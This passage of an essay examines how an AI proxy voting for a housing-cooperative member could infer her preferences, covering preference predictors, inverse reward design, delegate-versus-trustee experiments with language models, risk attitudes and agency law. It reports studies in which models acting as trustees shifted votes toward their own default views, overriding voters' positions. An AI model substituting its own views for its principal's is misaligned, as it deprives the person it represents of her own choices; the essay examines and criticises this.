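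People have many stable preferences, as the Twin-2K-500 study showed by asking participants the same questions twice. But the result doesn't show that their answers would stay the same if the questions were worded differently. Views that a person has never recorded may also be less stable. According to *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury*, people are more likely to change their minds about treatment choices they have not set out in an advance directive, a document stating their wishes in case they lose the ability to decide.

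### Settled, shifting and unformed answers

Sometimes the principal has a settled answer that nobody has asked for. If the cooperative proposed cameras in residents' bathrooms, Ana would presumably vote no whether she was asked on the bus, after an evening's reading, or in a bad mood. The question "what would she have chosen?" doesn't specify the circumstances, but here that doesn't matter because her answer is the same in all of them. The proxy therefore has one answer to predict, and more evidence about Ana should improve its prediction.

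In other cases the answer depends on how the question reaches her. Suppose there is an 80% chance that Ana would vote yes if the notice began with the fee cut, but only a 30% chance if it began with the insurer, and that the two notices are equally likely. A proxy that knew which notice she would read could predict yes for one and no for the other:

accuracy = (80% + 70%) / 2 = 75%

A proxy that didn't know which wording the notice used would do best by always predicting yes, and would be right 55% of the time, the average of 80% and 30%. To do better, it would need to learn the wording rather than more about Ana. Even then, it would be letting whoever wrote the notice decide her vote. Reporting the two forecasts separately would be more informative, since the 55% average doesn't show that her answer depends on the wording. The proxy would also need evidence that the wording affects Ana herself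 and not just the language model.

Ana may also have no answer until she deliberates. Her view would then depend on what she read, whom she talked to and how long she spent on it. The proxy could try to predict the conclusion she would probably reach, but different conversations could lead her to different conclusions, and she has had none of them. Her old votes may show which considerations would matter to her, but not how she would weigh them.

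In *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026) discuss Hannah Jones, a British girl with heart failure. At about 12, she refused a transplant, though her doctors thought she would probably die within months without one. She later changed her mind, had the operation, and at 18 said she was glad. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that being free to refuse may have given her the psychological space to reconsider, and that she might have remained opposed if doctors had forced the operation on her. If they are right, her later answer depended partly on how people treated her first one.

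Wilkinson and colleagues separate two questions that a predictor might address. One is what the older Hannah would choose if she could come back and make the decision. The other is whether she would later be glad of the decision someone had made. The answers can differ, partly because the decision itself can change what a person wants. A preference is self-reinforcing if people tend to grow attached to whichever option they get, and self-negating if they tend to wish for the other one. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that for either question "there may not be a simple or single answer".

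Ana might come to agree with her proxy's vote whichever way it voted. If the proxy supported the proposal and it passed, she might get used to the sensors and feel that she would have voted for them all along. If the proxy opposed it and it failed, she might come to value a home without them. Her later approval would therefore be weak evidence that the proxy had found a view she already held.

A 55% forecast doesn't show whether Ana's answer is settled, shifting or unformed. Collecting more of her past votes reliably helps only if her answer is settled, not if it depends on a notice nobody has written or a conversation she hasn't had.

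### Whether a correct prediction would be enough

Even if Ana has a settled answer and the proxy predicts it correctly, some critics would deny that acting on the prediction respects her. The most detailed version of this argument concerns the patient preference predictor, a tool that the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed for patients who can no longer decide. It would use survey data on the treatment many people would want in various situations to estimate what a particular patient would want, based on traits such as age and gender. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, describe three roles that Rid and Wendler considered for the tool. Surrogates and doctors could use its prediction as an aid to discussion, as a weak default that applies unless the surrogate objects, or as a strong default that they set aside only for compelling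 reasons.

Critics objected that such a prediction does not rest on the patient's own reasons. A woman might refuse tube feeding because of her faith, while the predictor reaches the same answer from her age and insurance status. In its strongest form, the objection is that decisions for a patient should use only the reasons, values and evidence that she took into account or would have. Another objection is that patients may care how others make decisions for them.

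Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* by proposing to fine-tune a language model, which means training it further, on material from the individual patient, such as emails, health records and questionnaire answers. The model would predict which treatment the patient would want, how she would want others to make the decision, and how certain she would be. The estimate of her certainty is valuable because it could show that she had no firm preference, but it would be hard to check if she had never discussed the subject.

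In April 2026, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues published a longer reply to critics of their proposal, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. They argue that it helps to know that a grandfather would refuse treatment in a coma with little chance of recovery, even if nobody knows why. They add that a language model can offer reasons for people to assess. In their example, it cites an old email in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate. If the email exists and the model reports it correctly, it would be good evidence of the man's own reasons, but it would not show that the model based its prediction on the email.

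In the reply, Earp and colleagues also concede to their critic Schwan that a predictor should look for the treatment most consistent with the patient's values, rather than the one the patient would have chosen. Like Phillips and Wendler, they would not let a morbid fear of needles rule out intravenous drugs. (Wendler is an author of both papers.) Aiming for consistency with values avoids some of the problems with hypothetical choices, but it makes accuracy harder to measure. The usual test, which they still recommend, compares predictions with what competent people say they would choose, and those answers may reflect the same fears.

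In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, published a month later, Marchegiani (2026) argues that personalised predictors fail whether or not the patient's files contain relevant evidence. If the files contain statements about the decision, her family and doctors would do better to read them directly, because they could see when she made each remark, to whom, and whether she was joking, details that fine-tuning can remove. If the files contain nothing relevant, the model relies on patterns from the general population while sounding like the patient. Marchegiani instead proposes a search tool that would show the patient's own words with dates and sources and leave the decision to her family and doctors.

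Earp and colleagues, the proposers, had already answered an earlier form of the worry about falling back on general patterns. They regard it as a technical problem, since developers can adjust how strongly a model reflects the personal data. They can, but giving the data more weight can't add a view that the data don't contain. Digital twins also tend to give the model's default answer, which further supports Marchegiani on this point.

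The claim that predictors are otherwise unnecessary is less convincing. Marchegiani counts reflections on risk and religious values as relevant evidence, but these can bear on a decision without settling it, so someone still has to draw the inference. A search of Ana's files would find her votes against cameras and for lower fees, which would make the conflict plain but wouldn't produce a vote.

Broström and Johansson (2007), in *Is hypothetical consent a substitute for actual consent?*, raise a more basic objection that would apply even to a perfect predictor. They examine the usual reasons for letting people make their own choices, such as the satisfaction of being in control and practice in deciding for themselves. An unconscious patient gets neither benefit when a surrogate correctly guesses her choice. They don't claim to have refuted every autonomy-based defence of substituted judgment,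 but they place the burden of proof on its defenders. Funer and Hempeler make a similar point by quoting the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who call a competent person's informed choice "an act of will, not the mere expression of a preference".

The people these tools are meant for seem to view them more favourably than the philosophers do. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% wanted a predictor to be part of the process if a car accident left them unable to decide. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 26 people who had recently made medical decisions for someone else. Twenty-one supported using a predictor if it made surrogates more accurate.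 The other five would not use one because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

A major theme in the surrogates' comments was that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made, including whether to use a predictor. The sample was small and not random, and the surrogates were judging a tool that didn't yet exist. Still, they supported advice they could ignore, and that support doesn't extend to a system that acts on its own predictions, as many voting agents do.

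### When the principal can still be asked

Unlike the patients in this debate, Ana is conscious and competent, and her proxy can message her. This weakens the objection that nobody can check the predictions, because she can say how she would vote and the proxy can compare her answer with its forecast. But if she forms her view while answering, a match shows only that the proxy predicted her answer to that question, asked at that time and in those words.

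The objections about Ana's reasons and about the process are also weaker, because she appointed her proxy and can decide what evidence it uses, whereas an unconscious patient may never have agreed to a predictor. If she is happy for it to handle routine votes by comparing her with similar residents, she has chosen that method herself. But her agreement covers only what she understood she was delegating, and may not extend to a trade-off she had no reason to expect.

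The objection that a predicted choice is not a real one is stronger when a real choice is available. Broström and Johansson note that few if any defenders of substituted judgment would let it override the informed choice of a competent patient. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (2026) likewise states that inferred preferences must not replace a patient's current account when she can take part. On the standard view, which Wilkinson and colleagues call the "right to be wrong", even a certain prediction that a competent adult will regret her decision is not enough to overrule her.

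This changes the lesson of the needle example. A surrogate may disregard a fear of needles that an unconscious patient regretted having, but a doctor may not inject a competent patient who refuses because of the same fear. If Ana's proxy thinks she is about to vote against her own values, it can tell her, but should still cast the vote she wants.

Marchegiani's warning about fluent guesses applies to Ana because a proxy can write a persuasive rationale in her style whether or not her record supports it. She can challenge the rationale if she reads it, but it may also persuade her. If she had not yet formed a view, she could adopt the proxy's guess as her own, and neither she nor the proxy could tell what she would have concluded without it.

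## Extrapolating from known values to a new case

If Ana's proxy votes on the sensor proposal without consulting her, it has to work out a new vote from her old ones. It could look for her most similar past decision, infer a principle behind several of them, see how people who usually agree with her voted, or estimate what she would conclude if she knew more. These methods use different evidence and can lead to different votes.

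### From old votes to a new one

The simplest method is to find the past choice most like the new one and repeat it. The proxy needs no theory of Ana's values, and she can easily check its work because it can point to a single vote. But it is hard to decide what counts as similar. Suppose the proxy describes every proposal by four features: whether it lowers fees, monitors residents, reaches inside the flats, and sends data to an outside company. The sensor proposal has all four. The hallway cameras had only monitoring, and an old proposal to cut fees had only lower fees, so each precedent shares one feature with the new case. The proxy votes no if it counts monitoring double and yes if it counts fees double, but it doesn't know how much each feature matters to Ana.

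A proxy can instead infer a principle that explains all of Ana's votes. A principle can cover cases unlike any precedent, and Ana can correct it if the proxy shows it to her. Usually, though, several principles fit. "Ana objects to monitoring in her building" and "Ana objects to being filmed" both explain her vote against the cameras. She would oppose the sensors under the first principle, but under the second she would accept them for the lower fees because they record no images.

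Choosing the simplest principle that fits a person's known values doesn't reliably identify the right one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing that an observer who favours simple explanations still can't rule out some absurd accounts of a person's behaviour, such as that she is trying to satisfy her preferences as little as possible. Builders can exclude such accounts by assuming that people mostly pursue what they want, but that assumption doesn't distinguish a dislike of monitoring from a dislike of being filmed.

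Borrowing from like-minded people brings in new evidence. Suppose three members of the cooperative have already voted on the sensors. Two who agreed with Ana on 90% and 80% of past votes said yes, and one who agreed with her on 70% said no. Weighting each vote by past agreement gives

support = (0.9 + 0.8) / (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) = 71%

so the proxy would vote yes. Other people's answers to the same question can be very informative, and they helped a simple statistical model beat a language model in the tests of digital twins. But Ana's neighbours may have shared her votes without sharing her reasons, and no earlier vote separated those reasons. The method also needs somebody to decide first. If the neighbours' votes came from their own proxies, Ana's proxy would be copying guesses.

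The most ambitious method is to estimate the principal's idealised judgment, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls extrapolated volition. Arbital's encyclopedia article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator has lemonade but no orange juice. You bring the lemonade because you think your friend would want it if they knew what you know. Yudkowsky would also ask what the person would want if they had considered more arguments and understood themselves better. Someone who wants to ban shoes of a certain colour, supposedly for everyone's good, might change their mind if they saw how much of the wish came from bitterness towards the people who wear them.

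For Ana, this means working out how she would vote after reading the insurer's contract, hearing the arguments on both sides, and understanding why the cameras bothered her. Bringing lemonade requires adding only one fact to a wish that is hardly in doubt, but Ana may not have a settled view yet.

Yudkowsky's full proposal is for a superintelligent AI acting for all of humanity, and Arbital warns that even "know more" is hard to define without bringing in further values. Arbital's advice about incoherent preferences is more useful for a proxy. Someone might prefer onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could work out what this person would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. If the answer varies wildly with how the helper explains the problem, Arbital suggests something less ambitious, such as letting the person choose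 and making sure the pizza isn't poisonous. It counts bringing green peppers because the helper likes them as unhelpful. A proxy does much the same when it fills a gap in Ana's values with the model's default.

Armstrong's work on concept extrapolation aims more narrowly to extend a single concept when the world changes. Ana's record contains something like an objection to surveillance, learned from a case about cameras. Her proxy could list the extensions of that objection that fit her votes: she might object to recording images of people, gathering any data about residents, or letting outsiders know what happens at home. The sensors fall under only the last two. If every plausible extension led to the same vote, the proxy would have a good reason to cast it, but these lead to different votes.

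The precedents are evenly split, the neighbours point to yes, the broader principle points to no, and Ana's idealised judgment depends on a contract she hasn't read. The proxy shouldn't follow the neighbours just because they give a definite number. The 71% depends on the assumption that they and Ana voted alike for the same reasons, and the other methods give reason to doubt that.

### Inverse reward design

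Ana may also have given her proxy written instructions. These have a similar weakness, because she wrote them with certain proposals in mind and a new one may be quite different. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives a precise way to allow for this in robots. An engineer often tells a robot what to do by writing a reward function, a formula for scoring outcomes, and the robot tries to maximise the score. The paper treats the written reward as evidence of what the engineer wants only in the situations she was designing for.

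In the paper's example, Alice, an engineer, builds a robot, Rob, to reach a target. She expects it to meet grass and dirt paths, so she rewards it for arriving quickly and staying off the grass. Rob then comes across lava, which Alice never considered. Her reward formula doesn't penalise lava, so a robot that follows the formula literally may drive straight in.

Let *s* be the weights Alice wrote for each kind of terrain, *w* a candidate for the weights she really wants, and *M* the environment she designed for. Let φ(*s*) be the amount of each terrain Rob would expect to cross in *M* if it followed *s*. Then *w* · φ(*s*), the sum of those amounts multiplied by the weights in *w*, measures how good Rob's behaviour would be by the candidate's standards. The method assumes that Alice is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in *M*:

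P(*s* | *w*, *M*) = exp(β *w* · φ(*s*)) / *Z*(*w*)

*Z*(*w*) is the sum of exp(β *w* · φ(*s′*)) over every reward *s′* she could have written, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β describes how good a designer Alice is. At zero, she writes rewards at random. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate:

P(*w* | *s*, *M*) ∝ P(*w*) × exp(β *w* · φ(*s*)) / *Z*(*w*)

Suppose Alice could have written only two rewards. The one she chose takes Rob over ten squares of dirt, and the other would have taken it over two squares of dirt and four of grass. Rob considers four candidates for what she wants, all of which value a square of dirt at −0.1. Three of them value a square of grass at −1 and a square of lava at 0, −10 and +10 respectively. The fourth values grass at +0.5 and lava at 0.

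The three candidates that penalize grass score the dirt route −1.0 and the grassy route −4.2. With β at 1, if any of these three captured what Alice wanted, she would have written the reward she did 96% of the time. The candidate that rewards grass scores the routes −1.0 and +1.8, and if it were the right one, she would have written that reward only 6% of the time. If all four were equally likely at the start, Rob now assigns a probability of just under 33% to each candidate that penalizes grass and 2% to the other. Rob has learned that Alice probably dislikes grass, but it has learned nothing about her view of lava because *M* contained none.

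Rob also has to plan with this uncertainty. Suppose it can take a shortcut over four squares of dirt and one of lava, or go round over ten squares of dirt. Its average estimate for lava is 0, so the shortcut has an expected score of −0.4 and the detour −1.0. A robot that maximises expected reward would drive into the lava even after doing the inference correctly, because averaging discards the uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it draw a sample of candidates and choose the route with the best worst case:

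chosen route = the route that maximises min over *w* of *w* · φ(route)

The worst score for the shortcut is −10.4, and for the detour it is −1.0, so Rob goes round.

The researchers tested the method on simulated grid maps, with no lava in the design environment and 5% lava in the test. Robots using it entered the lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. The method also helped when two sensors that had always agreed during design disagreed about lava, which looked like the target to one and like grass to the other. The robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

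In a harder test, Rob had no lava detector and had to work from 50 numerical measurements of each square. The method still did well when Alice fitted her reward directly to those measurements. It did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the labels were not a linear function of the measurements. This made it harder for Rob to find a reward that matched the behaviour Alice's reward produced, on top of working out how uncertain to be about it. Robots that took the reward literally also did worse, because the classifier could label lava as the target. Ana's proxy could make a similar mistake if it sorted proposals into fees, repairs and security before consulting her values. If it filed the sensor proposal under fees, it would then have no reason to be uncertain about it.

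Suppose Ana once told her proxy to support anything that lowers fees, when every such proposal was for cheaper cleaning or insurance for the building. Taken literally, her instruction requires a yes vote on the proposal involving data from her flat. Under inverse reward design, the instruction is good evidence of what she wants from cleaning contracts but no evidence of what she wants done with that data. To interpret instructions this way, the proxy would have to store each one along with the proposals Ana had in mind when she gave it.

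If a proxy plans for the worst case, its vote can depend on which outcome it treats as zero. Suppose the fee cut is worth 4 to Ana, and the proxy can't tell whether the sensors are worth 0 or −10 to her. Measured against rejecting the proposal, accepting it is worth +4 or −6, so the proxy votes no to avoid the possible loss. But if accepting is the reference point, rejecting is worth −4 or +6, and the same caution makes the proxy vote yes. Worst-case planning therefore favours whichever outcome the builder chose as the reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also met this problem and compared several reference points. Using the robot's starting position makes it stay put when it is very unsure, but using its typical behaviour in the design environment worked best in their tests. They expected the right choice to vary with the situation. For a ballot, the natural reference point is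 the building as it is now, though this favours leaving things alone even where that is harmful.

A robot that plans this way also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. The method works only if the candidates include something close to what the designer really wants. It also assumes that her mistakes are random, but people who write mandates probably make systematic mistakes, such as leaving out whatever they take for granted.

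Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to handling unforeseen cases, and later work has added them. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) describes a 2019 method, active inverse reward design, in which the person compares candidate rewards and the system picks the comparisons expected to be most informative. That method used a single training environment, while Liampas's version continues after the agent is in use. It groups the new environments the agent encounters into batches, asks the person to make comparisons for each environment, and carries what it has learned into the next batch. Meanwhile, the agent plans cautiously, maximizing either the worst-case reward or the average reward minus a multiple of the variance.

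Liampas found that this was more accurate and efficient than the earlier methods and adapted quickly to features it had not seen. The environments were 12-by-12 grids, much simpler than a housing cooperative. An ordinary principal also couldn't compare reward functions, though Ana could compare the votes each would produce.

### Voting as Ana would or for her good

Inverse reward design is meant to recover what a person wants, which suits the delegate standard. Under the trustee standard, a proxy would instead try to work out what is good for her. Edmund Burke made the classic case for the trustee standard in 1774, when he told the electors of Bristol that a representative who sacrificed his judgment to their opinion would be betraying them. Extrapolated volition falls between the two standards, since it begins with the principal's own values but can overrule what she would say today.

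*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when language models take on each role. The researchers had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary American voters. They chose some contested policies, on which experts disagree, such as the minimum wage and immigration, and others on which experts largely agree, such as vaccination and water fluoridation. To get the model default, they first asked each of four models for its view of every policy, with no voter in the prompt.

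In the delegate condition, the model predicted how each voter would vote. In the trustee condition, it estimated how good a yes and a no would be for that voter, and the researchers calculated the vote from these estimates. In one version the model gave a score from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods, and the total was

*U* = *u*₀ + α*u*₁ + α²*u*₂ + α³*u*₃ + α⁴*u*₄ + α⁵*u*₅

where α sets how much the future counts. In another version it gave just one short-term and one long-term score, which the researchers combined in a weighted average.

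The choice of α can decide a vote. Suppose the model predicts that sensors would be good for Ana at first and worse later, and over six periods it scores a yes vote at 70, 60, 45, 40, 40 and 40, and a no vote at 50 throughout. If α is 1, so that all periods count equally, the no vote wins 300 to 295. If α is 0.5, so that each period counts half as much as the one before, the yes vote wins 120 to 98. Ana's record may contain nothing about how she would weigh the next five years against the following 25.

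When the researchers gave heavy weight to long-term interests, the votes on contested policies moved towards the models' own views. The table shows the share of votes that matched the model default.

| Model | Delegate | Trustee, long-term |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Averaged over the models, support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The change was very uneven across voters. For Republican profiles, agreement with the default on contested policies rose from 19% to nearly 62%, while for Democratic profiles it fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. It also rose much more for low-income voters than for high-income ones. A Republican principal whose proxy switched from delegate to trustee could therefore find it voting against her on many issues she cared about.

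When acting as trustees, three of the four models moved closer to the experts on policies where experts agree. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. GPT-4o mini was the exception, mainly because its answers on tariffs and genetically modified food changed with the wording. Fulay and colleagues see a trade-off in which trustees make better-informed decisions on settled questions but more biased ones on open questions.

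The evidence for better-informed decisions is weaker than it looks, because the models' defaults matched the experts' view on every policy where the experts agreed. Votes that shifted towards the default would have moved closer to the experts' view whether or not the model took the voter's interests into account. To tell whether considering those interests made a difference, the researchers would have needed policies on which a model's default differed from the experts' view.

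The voters were also synthetic, so nobody could check whether the delegate predictions were right or whether the trustee votes would have served anyone. The models are old, and newer ones may behave differently. But the two larger models showed bigger gaps between the roles than their smaller counterparts, so the problem may persist in more capable models.

The experiment is a good reason to make a personal value proxy a delegate unless its principal has asked for something else. Fulay and colleagues also recommend telling users when a system is acting as a trustee. On the sensor proposal, a trustee's judgment of what is good for Ana would depend on how much she values a home without sensors. If her record doesn't show this, the model has to make its own estimate.

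### Which attitude to risk to assume

Even a proxy that knew exactly how Ana valued each outcome would need to know how she feels about risk. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the sensors cause no trouble, which is worth +10 to her because of the lower fees, and a 20% chance that the insurer misuses the data, which is worth −20. Rejecting the proposal is worth 0. The expected value of a yes vote is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, so a risk-neutral person would vote yes. Ana might reasonably vote no because she doesn't want to gamble with her privacy.

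Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, uses a theory that allows for both answers. Each person has a risk function *r*(*p*), which gives the weight she puts on a benefit that has probability *p*. For a choice with two possible outcomes,

value = worst outcome + *r*(*p*) × (best outcome − worst outcome)

where *p* is the probability of the best outcome. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the person is neutral about risk and a yes vote is again worth 4. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², it is worth −20 + 0.64 × 30 = −0.8, and she should vote no. Both attitudes are rational in Buchak's theory. The range of reasonable attitudes is a little narrower. Someone who never leaves home because she might have a car accident is consistent, but she gives too much weight to the worst case.

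In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma sets out three views on how to treat risk when choosing for someone else. On the first, the decision-maker can apply any rational attitude to risk, including their own. On the second, they must apply one particular attitude whoever they are choosing for. On the third, they must defer to the attitude of the person affected. Philosophers disagree about deference even when that person's attitude is known. Buchak thinks we must defer to it, while Luc Bovens thinks it perfectly reasonable to choose more conservatively for others than they would for themselves. Thoma suggests that the case for deference may be stronger when the decision would ordinarily belong to the person affected, as Ana's vote does. If Ana's record shows her attitude to risk, her proxy should apply that attitude.

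When the record doesn't show this, Buchak recommends caution. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a set of three papers from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, quotes her principle that we should assume a person has "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason" unless we know otherwise. Buchak's example is a driver who finds that the seatbelts in the back of a carpool vehicle are broken. The driver would need the passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to have the seatbelts repaired and arrive late, even if all the passengers would have preferred to go without. By this principle, Ana's proxy should vote no.

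Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the principle counts the harm of exposing people to losses but not the harm of denying them gains. A client whose financial planner is too cautious is less likely to lose her savings, but she misses the chance of a higher return and can reasonably complain about that. Treating losses as more important than missed gains is already risk-averse, so the principle assumes what it is meant to justify.

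The cautious default would also fit many people poorly. In experiments by Charles Holt and Susan Laury that the papers describe, 56% to 81% of participants were averse to risk, depending on the condition, 13% to 29% were neutral, and 6% to 15% liked risk. Most people are therefore somewhat cautious, but few can be at the upper limit of reasonable caution. Hecht (2021) goes further in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, arguing that it is sometimes permissible to gamble for another person even when the gamble has a lower expected value. This seems easier to justify when both people are vulnerable and have only bad options.

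Buchak's principle also requires the proxy to know which outcome is worst. If Ana is behind on her fees and could lose her flat, rejecting the fee cut may be the riskier choice. The seatbelt example is persuasive partly because everyone agrees that injury is worse than lateness. When a proxy doesn't know how its principal ranks the outcomes, it can't work out which choice is cautious, whatever it assumes about her attitude to risk.

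The company that runs the proxies may see risk differently from any one principal. Thoma's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* discusses the moral proxy problem, which is whether an artificial agent should act for its individual user or for the designers and regulators who control many such agents at once. In one example, a rescue centre can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Many people would save the one, and Thoma thinks this is neither irrational nor immoral. But if a designer has to settle 100 such choices together, always choosing the safe option saves 100 people, while always gambling saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. From the designer's point of view, refusing the gamble seems unreasonable.

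Thoma argues that designers must choose one of the two points of view, and that both have drawbacks. Cautious agents will almost certainly do worse overall, while neutral ones will sometimes make choices that their users would not endorse and might be blamed for. The case for the user's point of view is stronger for personal value proxies than in the rescue example. A company with 10,000 proxies could raise its users' average gain by making every proxy neutral about risk, but if an insurer misused Ana's data, it would be just as bad for her even if another user had saved money.

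Repetition matters when the same principal faces all the gambles. Many people would turn down a coin toss that would win them $1,000 or lose them $750. But each toss gains $125 on average, and over 100 tosses the chance of losing money overall is only about 7%. If Ana's proxy makes hundreds of small purchases for her, it should be close to neutral about the risk in each one, even if she dislikes risk. A contract that puts sensors in her home is a single large gamble, so the proxy should give her caution much more weight.

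Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish two kinds of agent by where their attitude to risk comes from. An off-the-shelf tool has an attitude set by its developer, perhaps one of several on a menu, like the conservative and aggressive portfolios in a pension plan. A proxy agent represents its user and should copy the user's attitude. The distinction matters when, for example, a financial adviser gambles a cautious client's retirement savings and wins. The client has lost nothing if she cares only about money, but the adviser has wronged her if she also cares about how others treat her savings. A voting proxy is much closer to a representative than to a tool, so its builder should find out how Ana handles risk rather than give every user the same setting. The papers also mention setting an agent's attitude from the user's demographic group, but a personal proxy would then still be using a default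 instead of its user's own attitude.

### Following the norms of a role

All these methods try to fill the gap in Ana's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for a broadly useful assistant. People construct their preferences from their values and reasons, change them over time, and may consider neither of two options better. A single score can work for buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to trade cost against quality or comfort. But a score learned in one context is unlikely to carry over to another, so Ana's votes on fees are a poor guide to what she would accept for her data.

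Instead, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role, which everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate. For a general assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant to Ana would presumably not open her home to an insurer because of two old votes, whatever probabilities it calculated from them. The proxy could follow a norm like that without first deciding how much Ana values privacy.

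This avoids false precision, but the proxy still has to predict Ana's preferences. Its main job is to represent her, so any sensible norm would require it to follow those preferences on most votes. Norms are more useful when her preferences don't settle the question, and in those cases the proxy would act for Ana much as it would for any other principal. Who writes the norms also matters a great deal. If the cooperative, the insurer and the company that sells the proxy all have a say, they may agree on a role that suits them better than it suits Ana.

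## What the law requires of people who decide for others

The law has detailed rules for people who decide for others. Legislators and judges developed most of them for the relatives and carers of adults who can no longer decide for themselves, and the rules have to work for decisions that nobody foresaw. The two recurring standards are substituted judgment and best interests. The best interests standard requires the choice that is best for the person, all things considered. Statutes combine the two standards in different ways, and the United Nations committee on disability rights wants to replace best interests for adults altogether.

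### Known expectations first, then best interest

A power of attorney is a document in which one person, the principal, authorises another, the agent, to act for her, often in case she later becomes unable to manage her affairs. Many American states have adopted the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a 2006 model statute that gives the agent three duties which the document cannot remove. The West Virginia Legislature's version, *§39B-1-114. Agent’s duties*, requires the agent to act in good faith, stay within the authority granted, and follow the principal's reasonable expectations as far as the agent actually knows them. An agent who doesn't know them must act in the principal's best interest.

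Whitton (2013), who was the official reporter for the Act, explains in *Understanding Duties and Conflicts of Interest* that this order reflects a policy preference for substituted judgment. The principal doesn't have to write her expectations down, and a detailed list could tie the agent to wishes that no longer suit her circumstances. In Whitton's example, a client, Douglas, gives his wife very broad powers because they have always made financial decisions together, so she can work out what he would want for their three children. If she died first, their eldest son would take over, but he knows little about his parents' finances and would have much less information for applying the same standard.

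The Act doesn't define "reasonable expectations", so an agent may not know whether general values count or only specific instructions. Whitton and a colleague, Lawrence Frolik, proposed a more detailed order for court-appointed guardians, which Whitton suggests lawyers could also write into powers of attorney. The decision-maker first follows any directions the person gave or wishes she stated on the matter. If there are none, the decision-maker relies on her general statements, actions, values and preferences. If those are missing too, the decision-maker works out her best interest from what professionals and people who care about her can report, and may also consider effects on others that a reasonable person in her position would consider. An English court used this last kind of reasoning in 1816 when it increased an allowance to the niece of a man who had lost capacity, on the assumption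 that someone in his position would rather pay than be embarrassed by her poverty.

Ana has given her proxy no directions about sensors, so under this order it would turn to her votes on cameras and fees, but those votes conflict. Whitton and Frolik accept that the evidence is sometimes insufficient for substituted judgment, and in that case the proxy would have to judge what is best for her. The model default has no place in this order because it is neither evidence of Ana's values nor an assessment of her welfare.

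States can also change the fallback. Maine Legislature's *§5-914. Agent's duties* keeps the duty to follow the principal's known expectations, but an agent who doesn't know them must meet the standards of care that apply to trustees. The principal's wishes come first in both states, so the difference matters only for the questions she left open.

Some acts need the principal's express permission even if she has authorised her agent to do everything she could do herself. Under the uniform Act, an agent needs an express grant to:

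- create, change or end a trust during her lifetime
- make gifts
- create or change rights of survivorship, which pass shared property to the surviving owner
- name or change the beneficiary of an asset such as an insurance policy
- delegate the agent's authority to someone else
- give up her rights under a joint annuity or a survivor's pension
- exercise powers she holds as a fiduciary for others
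- disclaim property that would otherwise come to her

Whitton describes the list as a precaution against principals accidentally giving agents the power to change their property holdings and estate plans. It applies even when the agent is sure the principal would agree. The item on delegation could matter for AI proxies, since a son who holds his mother's power of attorney would probably need her express permission before letting one make her decisions in his place.

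### Best interests from the person's point of view

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, makes a person's best interests the starting point for decisions made on her behalf. It covers people who can't make a particular decision because of an impairment of the mind or brain. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help her decide have failed, and an unwise decision is not enough to show that she lacks capacity.

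Section 4 then sets out what anyone deciding for her must do. The decision-maker must consider whether and when she is likely to regain capacity for this decision, and must encourage her to take part as far as is reasonably practicable. They must consider her past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything relevant she wrote while she had capacity, along with the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced her and any other factors she would probably have considered. Where it is practicable and appropriate, they must also consult her carers, anyone she named for the purpose, and anyone who holds her power of attorney.

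The section does not rank or weight these factors. A decision-maker who follows the procedure complies with the section by reasonably believing that the decision is in the person's best interests. So in principle, the decision-maker could conclude that the person would have refused something and still agree to it on her behalf.

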